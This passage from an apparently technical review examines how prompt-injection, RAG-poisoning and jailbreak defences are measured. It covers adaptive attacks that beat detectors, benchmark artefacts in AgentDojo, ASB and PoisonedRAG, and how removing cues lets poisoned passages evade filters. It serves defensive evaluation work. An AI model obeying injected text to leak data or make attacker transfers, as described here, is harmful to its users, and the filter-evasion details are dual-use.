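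Testing the parts in combination also showed that they interact. GPT-4o-mini was hardest to attack when it read only two emails, while the other model, Phi-3, was hardest to attack in the scenario that required it to find and leak a figure. Spotlighting stopped nearly all attacks on Phi-3 when there were many emails, but perhaps only because the model couldn't handle the altered formatting.

The contest shows how static and adaptive measures of a defence can give different results. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the 25,323 first-phase attacks that had triggered the tool, an LLM prompted to spot injections detected 99.4% of them. But in the scenario that required GPT-4o-mini to find and leak a figure, 32% of the teams that tried to beat this detector eventually succeeded. The success rate was 60% against a text classifier and 17% against all the defences together.

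A second phase used stronger defences, and nobody beat the full combination with GPT-4o-mini. But the organisers had changed the detectors, the prompts and the input cleaning at once, so the result can't show which change helped.

### How much of the result is effort

An adaptive ASR depends on the attacker's effort and skill as well as on the defence. Nasr and colleagues' contest, with over 500 participants, shows that raw success rates can be misleading. In one AgentDojo scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. This is probably because different people submitted different numbers of attempts and some had improved with practice, rather than because PromptGuard made the agent easier to attack. PIGuard's adaptive ASR was 28% in *AutoDojo*, 71% with Gemini in Nasr and colleagues' search and 79% on average in PIArena. Those tests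 also used different models and tasks, so effort explains only part of the variation.

Stating the budget answers part of this objection, because another tester can try to match a result such as "the attack succeeded in 71% of cases within 800 queries". Reporting results at several budgets is better, because it shows how much extra effort helps. *AutoDojo*'s ASR against PIGuard rose from 26.0% after two rewrites to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve, so extra effort brought only small gains overall.

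A defence can also increase the number of queries an attacker needs, a benefit that the final ASR doesn't measure. In the LLMail-Inject contest, teams that eventually succeeded needed an average of 89 attempts against the text classifier and 506 against the LLM detector, though the numbers varied enormously between teams. A supplier who had to send the company 500 suspicious emails would probably attract attention, but one with a private copy of the assistant could rehearse the attack there unnoticed.

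A fair comparison also requires giving the static attack as many tries as the adaptive one. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times without changing the text, the average success rate across five attacker goals rose from 57% to 80%. Repetition alone must therefore account for some of the gap between a single static attempt and hundreds of adaptive ones.

A query budget doesn't measure an attacker's skill. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that people also attempted, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two scored below the search. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a larger contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against each of 13 leading models.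 The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, which is more useful to a buyer than the fact that all of them failed at some point.

A verified success in an adaptive test proves that an attack exists, however much work it took to find, but a low attack success rate shows only that a particular attacker with a particular budget found few attacks. A better attacker might still find more.

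## Results produced by the test environment or test data

An attack success rate (ASR) can mislead even when the attacker is strong, because the test environment or the test data may have produced the result. For example, if every false hotel page in a test of the staff assistant is about 40 words long and the company's own passages are about 150, a filter that rejects short passages would catch every false page, but a real attacker could easily write a longer one. The filter's perfect score would be a harness artefact, which is a result that disappears when the tester changes a feature of the test that is irrelevant to the real threat.

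Other results are true but narrow, such as a filter's perfect score in a test that contains only injected email commands. Wang and colleagues found that prompt injection benchmarks commonly produce narrow results because the agent can usually plan its actions from the user's request alone, without basing the next step on what a tool returns. A defence that refuses too readily can therefore look secure in these tests, even though it would be useless to an employee who asks the assistant to do whatever an invoice requires.

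*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means the harness reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

Faults in test data are probably widespread. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed LLM security papers for known pitfalls, including spurious correlations, where a system relies on a feature that is only accidentally linked to the right answer. The reviewers rated this pitfall "likely present" in over 20% of the papers, a label they used when they had no explicit evidence. The papers discussed only 15.71% of the pitfalls that the reviewers considered at least likely.

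### Tools the agent did not choose

Agent Security Bench (ASB) is a benchmark for agents that use tools. The agent receives a request and a list of tools, then writes a plan with at least two steps and names the tools for each step. One tool on the list belongs to the attacker, and the attack counts as successful if the agent calls it. *Indirect Prompt Injections*, the source of the staged attack test on AgentDojo's Slack suite, also looked for faults in ASB, AgentDojo and a third benchmark.

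In one ASB case, an agent acting as a financial analyst had to assess an investment in a new sector. The agent planned to fetch market data and then use a portfolio manager, but not the attacker's tool, LoanFraud. ASB's code then added LoanFraud to both steps. The agent now seemed to have selected the tool, and a call to it counted as a successful injection.

The researchers removed this step and let the agent choose freely from the full list, which still contained the attacker's tools. They report that GPT-4o's ASR fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. However, the first figure matches their detailed result for GPT-4o with a delimiter defence, while the second is for GPT-4o without a defence. These are the results without a defence in both versions:

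| Model | Original ASB | Free choice of tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.50% | 9.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.58% | 52.92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.92% | 10.75% |

The forced tools account for 86% of the ASR with GPT-4o but only 15% with Llama. This may be because Llama sometimes called every available tool at every step, so it may have called the attacker's tool even when the injection had no effect on it. Running the same cases without injected text would show how often this happens, but the published results for those runs cover only utility.

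Llama's behavior also exposed a fault in the utility score. ASB's tools return fixed responses whatever the arguments, and a task counts as complete once the agent has called certain tools, so Llama's score of 100% with no attack doesn't show that it did useful work.

The forced tools also exaggerated the absolute benefit of defences. The researchers' defence, the Sanitizer, lowered GPT-4o's ASR by 51 percentage points in the original ASB and by less than 7 in the repaired one. The relative reductions were similar, at 76% and 72%, so a tester who reported only those would have missed the difference.

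A malicious tool may be part of the real threat if employees can install tools from other companies. But an attacker who can only plant text can't edit the agent's plan after it's written, so the forced addition is an artefact of the test for that threat too.

### An unpayable bill and an inbox count

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. In the original test, the attack text replaced the items, the amount and the account number. GPT-4o made the attacker's transfer and then asked the user for the details of the bill. An agent that ignored the injection would also have had to ask for them, so the task was not valid. In the repaired version, the attack text comes after the complete bill. The agent still made the attacker's transfer, but it also paid the bill.

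Other faults were in the scoring. In one Slack task, the agent has to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. The utility check required Alice's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before. If the attacker's goal was also to send Alice a message, an agent that sent both messages failed the check even though it had done what the user asked.

After the researchers repaired both kinds of fault, GPT-4o's utility under attack with no defence rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. The attack success rate hardly changed, from 34.22% to 34.32%. The original AgentDojo had therefore overstated how much attacks disrupted the user's work, but not how often they succeeded.

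Some of the rise comes from a change of definition. AgentDojo's utility under attack excludes cases with adversarial side effects, so the original check was meant to fail an agent that also sent the attacker's message. The inbox count enforced this crudely, since it would also fail an agent that split its summary into two messages.

The repaired check may be too lenient. In the example printed in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, the agent sends Alice only the attacker's link and gives the summary to the user instead, yet the check counts the task as complete. Either the printed record omits a message, or the repaired check passes a failed task.

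The researchers' repairs also removed an apparent advantage of their own defence, the Sanitizer. With GPT-4o, its lead over no defence in utility under attack shrank from 7.1 points to 0.4, which is well within the variation between runs.

*agentdojo inspect*, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's modified copy of AgentDojo, also fixed bugs in the task suites, and most of these fixes are now in the original. An AgentDojo result is therefore hard to interpret without the version number.

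### A benchmark with no legitimate work

InjecAgent, the third benchmark, tests whether agents follow instructions injected into tool responses. The tool calls are fixed in advance, so the agent can't complete a user's task, and the benchmark doesn't measure utility.

On InjecAgent's strongly worded attacks, the Protect AI detector lowered GPT-4o's ASR from 3.8% to zero. The same detector cut GPT-4o's utility on AgentDojo from 83.0% to 40.5% with no attack present. A tester who used only InjecAgent would correctly report that none of these attacks succeeded, but would not see the drop in utility.

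Detectors need harmless examples for the same reason. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) lists 1,054 samples in InjecAgent, all of them malicious, so a detector that flags everything would get a perfect score. Training on several datasets doesn't necessarily help, because if every text in InjecAgent's format is malicious and every prompt in another dataset is harmless, a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack.

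### The question inside the poisoned passage

The published code for PoisonedRAG starts each planted passage with an exact copy of the target question, which helps the retriever select the passage. Copying the question also makes the passage easy to detect, because ordinary documents rarely contain a user's exact question.

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) measured how much filters depend on this cue. They deleted the question from the start of each PoisonedRAG passage for the NQ dataset and changed nothing else. The retriever still selected 93% of the passages for their target questions. The collection held about 24,000 documents, and Kumar and Sahaym expect the share to be lower in one with millions. An attacker facing a very large collection may therefore need the question, or something that works as well, but can mostly do without it in a smaller one.

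Researchers re-implemented RAGuard, a published filter that compares how predictable the wording is in the two halves of a passage and also measures the passage's similarity to the question. When the question was deleted from the poisoned passages, the share of them that RAGuard missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. The share of clean passages it removed stayed at about 6%. A rule that looked for little more than the exact question did better than RAGuard on the original passages, missing no poisoned passages and removing 2.5% of clean ones, but it missed 88.2% of the poisoned passages after the deletion.

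Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned passages. Eight verifiably used passages that contained the question, including RAG Security Bench by Zhang and colleagues. Five used passages with a different cue, such as repeated text or unusual length, and two used passages without the question. Kumar and Sahaym couldn't tell from the published material which kind of passage the remaining six used.

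The deletion had much less effect on filters that compare passages with one another. Kumar and Sahaym ran the published code of TrustRAG on sets of ten passages, five of them poisoned. It removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages when they contained the question and 98.0% when they did not. PoisonedRAG plants five similar passages for each question, and TrustRAG looks for such groups. That similarity is another cue, and it would be absent if an attacker planted only one passage.

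### Good ranking with a bad threshold

Most filters give each passage a score and remove those above a threshold. Researchers often summarise the scores with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC is convenient for comparing filters because it doesn't depend on the threshold, but a deployed filter has to use a threshold.

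Suppose the staff assistant's filter removes every passage that scores above 0.8. Clean passages score at most 0.3 and poisoned ones at least 0.9, so the AUROC is 1 and the filter catches every poisoned passage. An attacker then removes a cue from the poisoned passages, which lowers their scores to between 0.5 and 0.6. They still rank above every clean passage, so the AUROC remains 1, but the filter now misses all of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch them again.

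Something similar happened in tests on medical documents. Kumar and Sahaym trained their own filter, then padded the short poisoned passages with shuffled words until they were as long as ordinary ones. The table compares this filter with RAGuard. The last column shows the miss rate with the threshold reset to allow 5% false positives.

| Filter and passages | AUROC | Miss rate at deployed threshold | Miss rate at 5% false positives |
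|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, NQ, with question | 0.953 | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| RAGuard, NQ, question deleted | 0.758 | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| Trained filter, medical, original length | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained filter, medical, padded | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |

RAGuard on the original NQ passages and the trained filter on the padded medical passages had the same AUROC, but RAGuard missed a fifth of the poisoned passages and the trained filter missed nearly all of them. A new threshold would recover much of the trained filter's performance, but it wouldn't help RAGuard after the deletion, because RAGuard's ranking had deteriorated.

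The trained filter had learned to classify short passages as poisoned. When Kumar and Sahaym removed passage length from its inputs, it missed only 2.6% of the padded passages. A different type of model with the same inputs as the original filter missed none, so the failure came from how the original filter used passage length, not just from the data.

Twelve of the 21 surveyed evaluations did not report a false positive rate at the threshold the defence would use. Without that rate, a low miss rate means little, because a filter can miss few attacks simply by removing most passages, including most of the clean ones.

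Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge most of the limits of their evidence. They tested four document collections with 40 evaluation questions each, using one small retriever and no re-ranker. For three of the collections, they generated the poisoned passages from published templates. They also propose two statistics for predicting which test sets will be too easy for filters: how many poisoned passages contain the question, and how far the lengths of poisoned and clean passages overlap. The predictions held for the four collections as a whole, but their direction was wrong for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence. A tester can use the statistics to identify datasets that may be too easy, but not to predict how a particular filter will perform on them.

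Their own harness had also produced an artefact. In an earlier draft, they reported that a re-implemented defence called DRS removed 94.5% of the clean medical passages. This happened because they had calibrated it on 199 documents, too few for the method to work. With the calibration size its inventors specified, it removed 3.5%.

### Original and rewritten cases

A benchmark without these faults can still give a misleadingly low ASR if its cases are too similar. Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine binary properties, such as whether the injection is visible to the user and whether it takes effect only under a condition. Each pair of properties can combine in four ways, so the 36 pairs give 144 combinations. The nine benchmarks together lacked 19 of these.

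They also ran the 40 original AgentDojo cases and their conditional, on-topic rewrites on two models older than GPT-5.6-Luna, again without an added defence:

| Model | Original cases | Rewritten cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 45% |

With GPT-5.6-Luna, none of the attacks in the original cases succeeded against any of the tested defences, so those cases can't be used to compare them. In the rewritten cases, one of 40 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, eight against MELON, and seven with no defence. MELON may miss an injection that depends on the user's real request, because the injection may stay inactive when MELON reruns the agent with a different request.

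The comparison doesn't show which of the new properties raised ASR. Chang and colleagues warn that the original and rewritten cases can differ in the user's task, the attacker's goal and the criterion for success. In one of their examples, the attacker's original goal is to make the agent email all the user's files to an outsider and then delete the sent message. In the rewritten case, the goal is only to make the agent add a sentence with a contact address to its answer. The second goal is easier to achieve and less harmful, so a higher ASR on such cases needn't mean the attack is more dangerous.

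They also chose GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it did so well on the original cases, so the winner's curse may explain some of its increase. The two older models had larger increases, which suggests that this is not the main explanation. Each result comes from one run of 40 cases, and the 95% interval for 17.5% is about 9% to 32%.

The original result of zero is therefore best understood as correct, but only for a narrow set of conditions. Attackers can make an injection conditional or keep it on the user's topic, so the changed features are relevant to the threat.

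### Checks that a framework can run

A framework can test for many of these faults automatically. It can check that a task is still solvable by inserting the attack text and replaying a correct sequence of tool calls. It also has to check that every value the agent needs is still in the user's request or in something the agent can read. Replay alone would not have caught the unpayable bill, because the correct sequence already contains the account number.

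*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that a scoring check test exactly what the task states, and that developers try the check on positive and negative cases. For the message to Alice, a positive case would be a summary sent in two parts, and a negative case would be a message containing only the attacker's link.

An undefended control shows whether there are any successful attacks for a defence to prevent. In *Render Before Reading*, where the agent often put off financial actions, the undefended attack success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 was zero, so any added defence would have looked perfect. A low undefended rate also leaves little room for comparison. In *AutoDojo*, the fixed attack rarely succeeded on DeepSeek-v4-Pro even without a defence, so its zero success rate with PIGuard was little evidence that the defence worked. The adaptive attack succeeded in 8.2%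 of cases with PIGuard in place, a higher rate than the fixed attack achieved with no defence.

A second control keeps the scoring but removes the injection. Any "successful attacks" that remain must have another cause, such as an agent that calls every tool.

A tester can look for cues by checking how well a trivial rule does. *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of recorded agent runs for testing detectors, includes this check on its own data. A lookup that ignored the agent's behaviour and only matched the simulated environment to those in the training data correctly classified 86.1% of test runs as attacked or not, compared with 55.8% for always giving the more common answer. Almost every environment in the test data was also in the training data, so a detector could do well by memorising environments. Keeping each environment in only one of the two sets would remove this cue.

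Once a tester has found a cue, the next step is to remove it while changing as little else as possible, which is harder than it sounds. For example, when Kumar and Sahaym lengthened poisoned medical passages with ordinary medical sentences, RAGuard's miss rate rose from zero to 51.9%. Length was not the cause, because the miss rate was zero when they added the same number of shuffled words instead. The fluent sentences had made the passages look more natural to RAGuard.

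The attack also has to work after the edit. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both the question and the length cue from the medical passages, their trained filter missed every poisoned passage that reached it. But the retriever selected only 18% of the edited passages, so no more than that could have reached the model.

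## How attack success is judged and counted

Testers can report different attack success rates (ASRs) from the same set of answers. Suppose the staff assistant answers a question about the Paris hotel limit five times, with the attacker's page in its document collection. One answer gives the false limit, another quotes it but warns the employee not to trust it, and the other three give the correct limit. A tester who checks only whether the attack worked at least once records a success. The ASR is 20% if the tester counts only answers that endorse the false limit, and 40% if the tester counts every answer that contains the false number.

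### What an ASR estimates

An attack success rate describes a finished test, but people use it to draw conclusions about untried attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds in a specified situation. Defining that probability requires stating what counts as success, what goals attackers have, and what conditions they work under, such as their access to the system and their number of tries. The judge is only a stand-in for the true success criterion, and the test cases are only a stand-in for the full range of goals.

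For the staff assistant, the quantity might be the probability that a supplier who can send one invoice gets the supplier list forwarded to an outside address. A supplier who can send 50 invoices has a different probability of success against the same assistant.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates (ASRs). The two underlying quantities must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each ASR must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Adding patients would narrow the confidence intervals but would not make the comparison fair.

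Their examples are all jailbreaks, but the reasoning also applies to LLM applications because it depends only on how testers count tries and judge results. Judging is often easier for applications, since a program can check an agent's actions directly. But the test conditions are harder to specify, because they include the retriever, the permissions and the user's task, and the attacker may not control when an employee triggers the attack.

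The test cases can also make a measurement invalid. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in its political category against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. Attack goals for agents also vary in how harmful they are. The five goals that CAISI averaged in its AgentDojo tests ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so the average is a poor measure of the risk of serious harm.

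### Several tries at the same goal

Testers usually count a goal as achieved if any attempt at it succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. Therefore:

P(at least one success in *K* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01, the probability is 1% for one attempt, 39.5% for 50 and 98.1% for 392.

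In a jailbreak comparison published in 2023, Huang and colleagues' own method sampled eight answers to each request under each of 49 settings, such as different temperatures, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and a separate judge decided whether it was harmful. The rival method took 500 steps to optimise a string of text to add to the request, then generated a single answer. On Llama 2 13B, Huang and colleagues' method had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 and the rival had 0.31, and they concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues object that 0.89 estimates how often at least one of 392 answers succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often a single answer does. A fairer test would also have given the rival 392 answers, using the strings it produced during optimisation.

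A further experiment tested whether the settings mattered, using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The attack success rate (ASR) for a single answer stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, successes were therefore spread over many requests with low success rates instead of concentrated in a few with high rates.

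In a hypothetical test of 100 requests, if 20 always succeed and the other 80 never do, the ASR is 20% however many times the tester tries. If every request instead has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, the ASR is still about 20% after one attempt but almost 100% after 49.

Repeating a plain request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests unaltered to Llama 2 7B, sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature, and obtained an ASR of 0.83. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, the best reached 0.88 with about 50 tries, and many of the others scored below 0.6. The two tests used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. Some of the successes were also answers to requests that were not really harmful.

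Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test on the same model at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. A model judge found that none of their 50 unaltered requests succeeded with one answer, but 50% did within 100 answers. An informal check by hand put the second rate at about 42%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates are out of date, but a new attack that uses many tries still needs to succeed more often than repeating the unaltered request the same number of times.

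Repeated attempts can also raise the success rate of attacks on newer agents. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

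The formula would have predicted a much steeper rise. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, over 99% of attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts. CAISI's average of 57% on one attempt would have risen to nearly 100% after 25, but CAISI measured 80%. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some cases and almost never in others. A tester therefore has to measure the ASR for many attempts, because it can't be calculated from the average for one.

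### Budgets and the ranking of attacks

The number of tries can determine which attack looks stronger. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 jailbreak attacks the same number of calls to the target model and recorded the share of 200 requests that had succeeded after each call. After five calls to Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that uses another LLM to search for better wording had succeeded on 60.5% of requests, compared with 43.5% for one that only makes random changes. After 100 calls, the random attack led 96.0% to 91.5%. That lead is nine requests and could be chance, but the first attack's large early advantage had certainly disappeared.

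Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna 7B, an older open model, with 50 requests and a model judge:

| Attack | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fictional scenario | 32% (1 answer) | 66% (5 answers) |
| Repeated rewriting | 64% (up to 25 answers) | 16% (up to 5 answers) |

The rewriting attack led the fixed scenario by 32 points in the original test but trailed it by 50 in the revised one. The number of answers may not explain the whole reversal, because the revised test also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version only once.

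The ranking of two attacks can depend on how many candidate texts each is allowed to test. *Divide and Inject* (2026) compared two adaptive injection attacks, with equal budgets of candidate texts, on agents that work with email, GitHub and Slack. At the full budget, their average success rates were 61.4% and 32.8%. On GPT-4.1, however, the attack with the lower average was ahead early in the search, and the other caught up only later. A tester with a small budget could therefore have ranked them the other way round for that model.

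Equal numbers of candidates don't mean equal use of resources either, since the more successful attack used much longer texts. Similarly, He et al. count calls to the target separately from calls to the attacker's own model, because an attacker may have plenty of computing power but few chances to contact the target before someone notices. The company can use a curve of ASR against the number of tries to find the rate for as many tries as a supplier could plausibly make.

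Some testers instead measure whether an attack works every time. If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *p*^*k*. An attack that works 90% of the time would succeed ten times in a row only about 35% of the time. This measure suits tests that assume an attacker has one chance and needs a reliable attack.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, lowered the ASR of jailbreaks by 12 to 24 percentage points. One attack's ASR fell from 96% to 80%, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. The drop vanished when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from inconsistent verdicts and is not evidence that the attacks were unreliable. To measure an attack's reliability, a tester has to run the same attack against the application repeatedly and keep the judge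 fixed. The paper gives the number of test prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another, so the precision of these figures is unclear.

A hosted judge model may give inconsistent verdicts even with its temperature set to zero. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 ordinary prompts ten times each to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at that setting. The repeated answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku and 58.5% of the time for Sonnet.

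### What a judge's errors do to the rate

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Let *a* be the true success rate. Real successes then contribute TPR × *a* to the reported rate, and failed attacks contribute FPR × (1 − *a*), so:

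expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The table shows the expected counts for 100 attacks on each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
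| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes counted, out of 50 | 38 | 45 |
| Failures counted as successes, out of 50 | 8 | 15 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 errors on each system, but on system B most of them are false positives. A tester who knew only that the judge was 80% accurate on both would probably conclude that system B was less safe.

The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Both models date from 2024, but the problem is not specific to them.

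False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed, as with many current models. Suppose the true ASR is 1%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. The reported ASR would be about 5.9%, and roughly 85% of the reported successes would be false positives. A perfect defence would lower the reported ASR only to 5%, so it would seem almost useless.

If the error rates are known, the tester can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

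*a* = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems in the table. To estimate the two error rates, the tester needs a separate sample of hand-labelled answers for each application and type of attack. Correcting system B's score with system A's error rates would give 73%, which is worse than no correction.

Repeated attempts make false positives more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 98.1% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless answers as a success. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sampled 100 answers to each plain request. The model judge gave an ASR of 50%, but keyword matching gave 100%. Keyword matching counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, including some incoherent ones.

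The two judges' results differed even more for attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. Keyword matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), the highest rate of the eight attacks, while the model judge counted four (2.7%), the lowest. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the selected answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

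### Matching words and matching actions

Tests of corpus poisoning often check whether the response contains the attacker's answer. *InceptionRAG* (2026), for example, counts a success if the response contains the false answer or one of several paraphrases, which help the judge catch successes it would otherwise miss. But this method would also count a response that quotes the false hotel limit to reject it, or an ambiguous response of the kind De Stefano and colleagues put in a separate class.

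String matching is more reliable when it examines an agent's actions. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if a target string appears in the arguments of an action the agent takes. The attack therefore succeeds if the staff assistant sends an email to the attacker's address, but not if it only tells the employee about the address. The rule can still produce errors because it accepts the string in any argument. For example, an assistant that emailed the security team a warning quoting the address would count as compromised. Checking only the recipient field would avoid this error.

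An attacker may need the agent to take a particular action without the user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest in which an attack had to satisfy two judges. One judged the agent's tool calls, and the other judged its visible reply, checking, for example, whether the agent had concealed the injection from the user. The tool call alone is the better criterion for a threat such as a leaked supplier list, because even if the assistant admits to forwarding the list and an employee alerts someone, the list has already left the company.

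### Four answers to every question

Dahal and Xiong tested what happens to the ranking of defences when the judge changes. For each question, they saved four answers:

| | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passages | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
| Poisoned passages | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |

The question, the attacker's chosen answer, the model and its settings are the same for all four answers. Comparing answers 3 and 4 shows which attack successes the defence prevented and which it introduced. Comparing answers 1 and 2 shows whether the defence produces the attacker's answer even without an attack.

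Clean answers can mislead a tester who only subtracts their score from the poisoned score. Under string matching on HotpotQA, the filter TrustRAG raised the number of clean answers containing the attacker's answer from 17 to 29 out of 100, while the number of poisoned answers containing it stayed at 60. The increase attributed to poisoning therefore fell from 43 to 31, but this apparent 12-point benefit came entirely from worse clean answers.

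The main tests used PoisonedRAG attacks on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions (NQ), with five retrieved passages and Llama 3 8B. Besides TrustRAG, Dahal and Xiong tested KeywordAgg, which gets an answer from each passage separately and combines the answers' keywords, and a prompt that warned the model about unreliable evidence. The table shows the results with one planted passage per question. Both judges scored the same saved answers, and the model judge, GPT-4o-mini, could also return "uncertain".

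| Dataset and defence | String match | Model judge: endorsed | Model judge: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, none | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| HotpotQA, KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 | 13 |
| HotpotQA, warning prompt | 72 | 61 | 10 |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 10 |
| NQ, none | 64 | 42 | 11 |
| NQ, KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 | 13 |
| NQ, warning prompt | 70 | 55 | 13 |
| NQ, TrustRAG | 46 | 7 | 11 |

TrustRAG was the best defence on both HotpotQA and NQ when the model judge counted successful attacks. With string matching, it was no better than using no defence on HotpotQA and slightly worse than KeywordAgg on NQ. The warning prompt was worse than no defence under both methods.

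The tie on HotpotQA arose because TrustRAG seemed to prevent 20 successful attacks and introduce 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. The string match had counted the other 14 introductions as successful attacks because the defended answer mentioned the attacker's answer, even though it questioned or rejected the planted evidence.

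This review explains only part of the gap between the judges. Subtracting 6 from 16 gives a net reduction of 10 successes, while the model judge's count fell by 24. The remaining 14 must come from answers that contained the attacker's string both with and without the defence, or from the model judge's errors and uncertain labels.

Some tests could not have detected attacks that succeed only when a defence is added, whether or not those successes are genuine. *InceptionRAG* applies defences only to attacks that succeeded without one, and reports the share that still succeed. This saves computing time but misses any harm a defence does on the skipped questions. For TrustRAG on HotpotQA, this method would give 40 out of 60, or 67%, and would leave out the 20 matches that appeared only with the defence.

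Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that make the assistant abstain when the retrieval scores show an unusual pattern. They set the thresholds to flag about 1% of clean questions. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, two of the detectors each stopped 59 of the 60 answers that matched the attacker's. With five, they stopped none of 96. The detectors rely on contrast between the scores, but with five planted passages, everything the assistant retrieved came from the attacker. One detector showed the same drop in a test with Mistral 7B in place of Llama. A defence's score is therefore incomplete without the number of planted documents, which is another part of the attacker's budget.

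### Errors by model judges

A model judge may only replace one set of errors with another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges with 6,642 human-verified labels in jailbreak tests and found that the judges' performance often fell to nearly random. Judges that had agreed well with people in earlier checks did badly when the attack, the target model or the type of harm changed. Many attacks owed part of their reported success to fooling the judge rather than obtaining harmful content.

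The judge in Dahal and Xiong's tests had the narrower task of deciding whether an answer endorsed a particular false claim. They labelled 100 answers by hand without knowing which defence had produced them. An attacker's answer was defined for 95 of these. The judge was uncertain about 26 and agreed with the human label on 64 of the other 69. Agreement was therefore 93% when the judge gave a definite verdict, but 67% if uncertainty counts as disagreement. They deliberately included many difficult cases in the sample, so agreement over all the answers may be higher.

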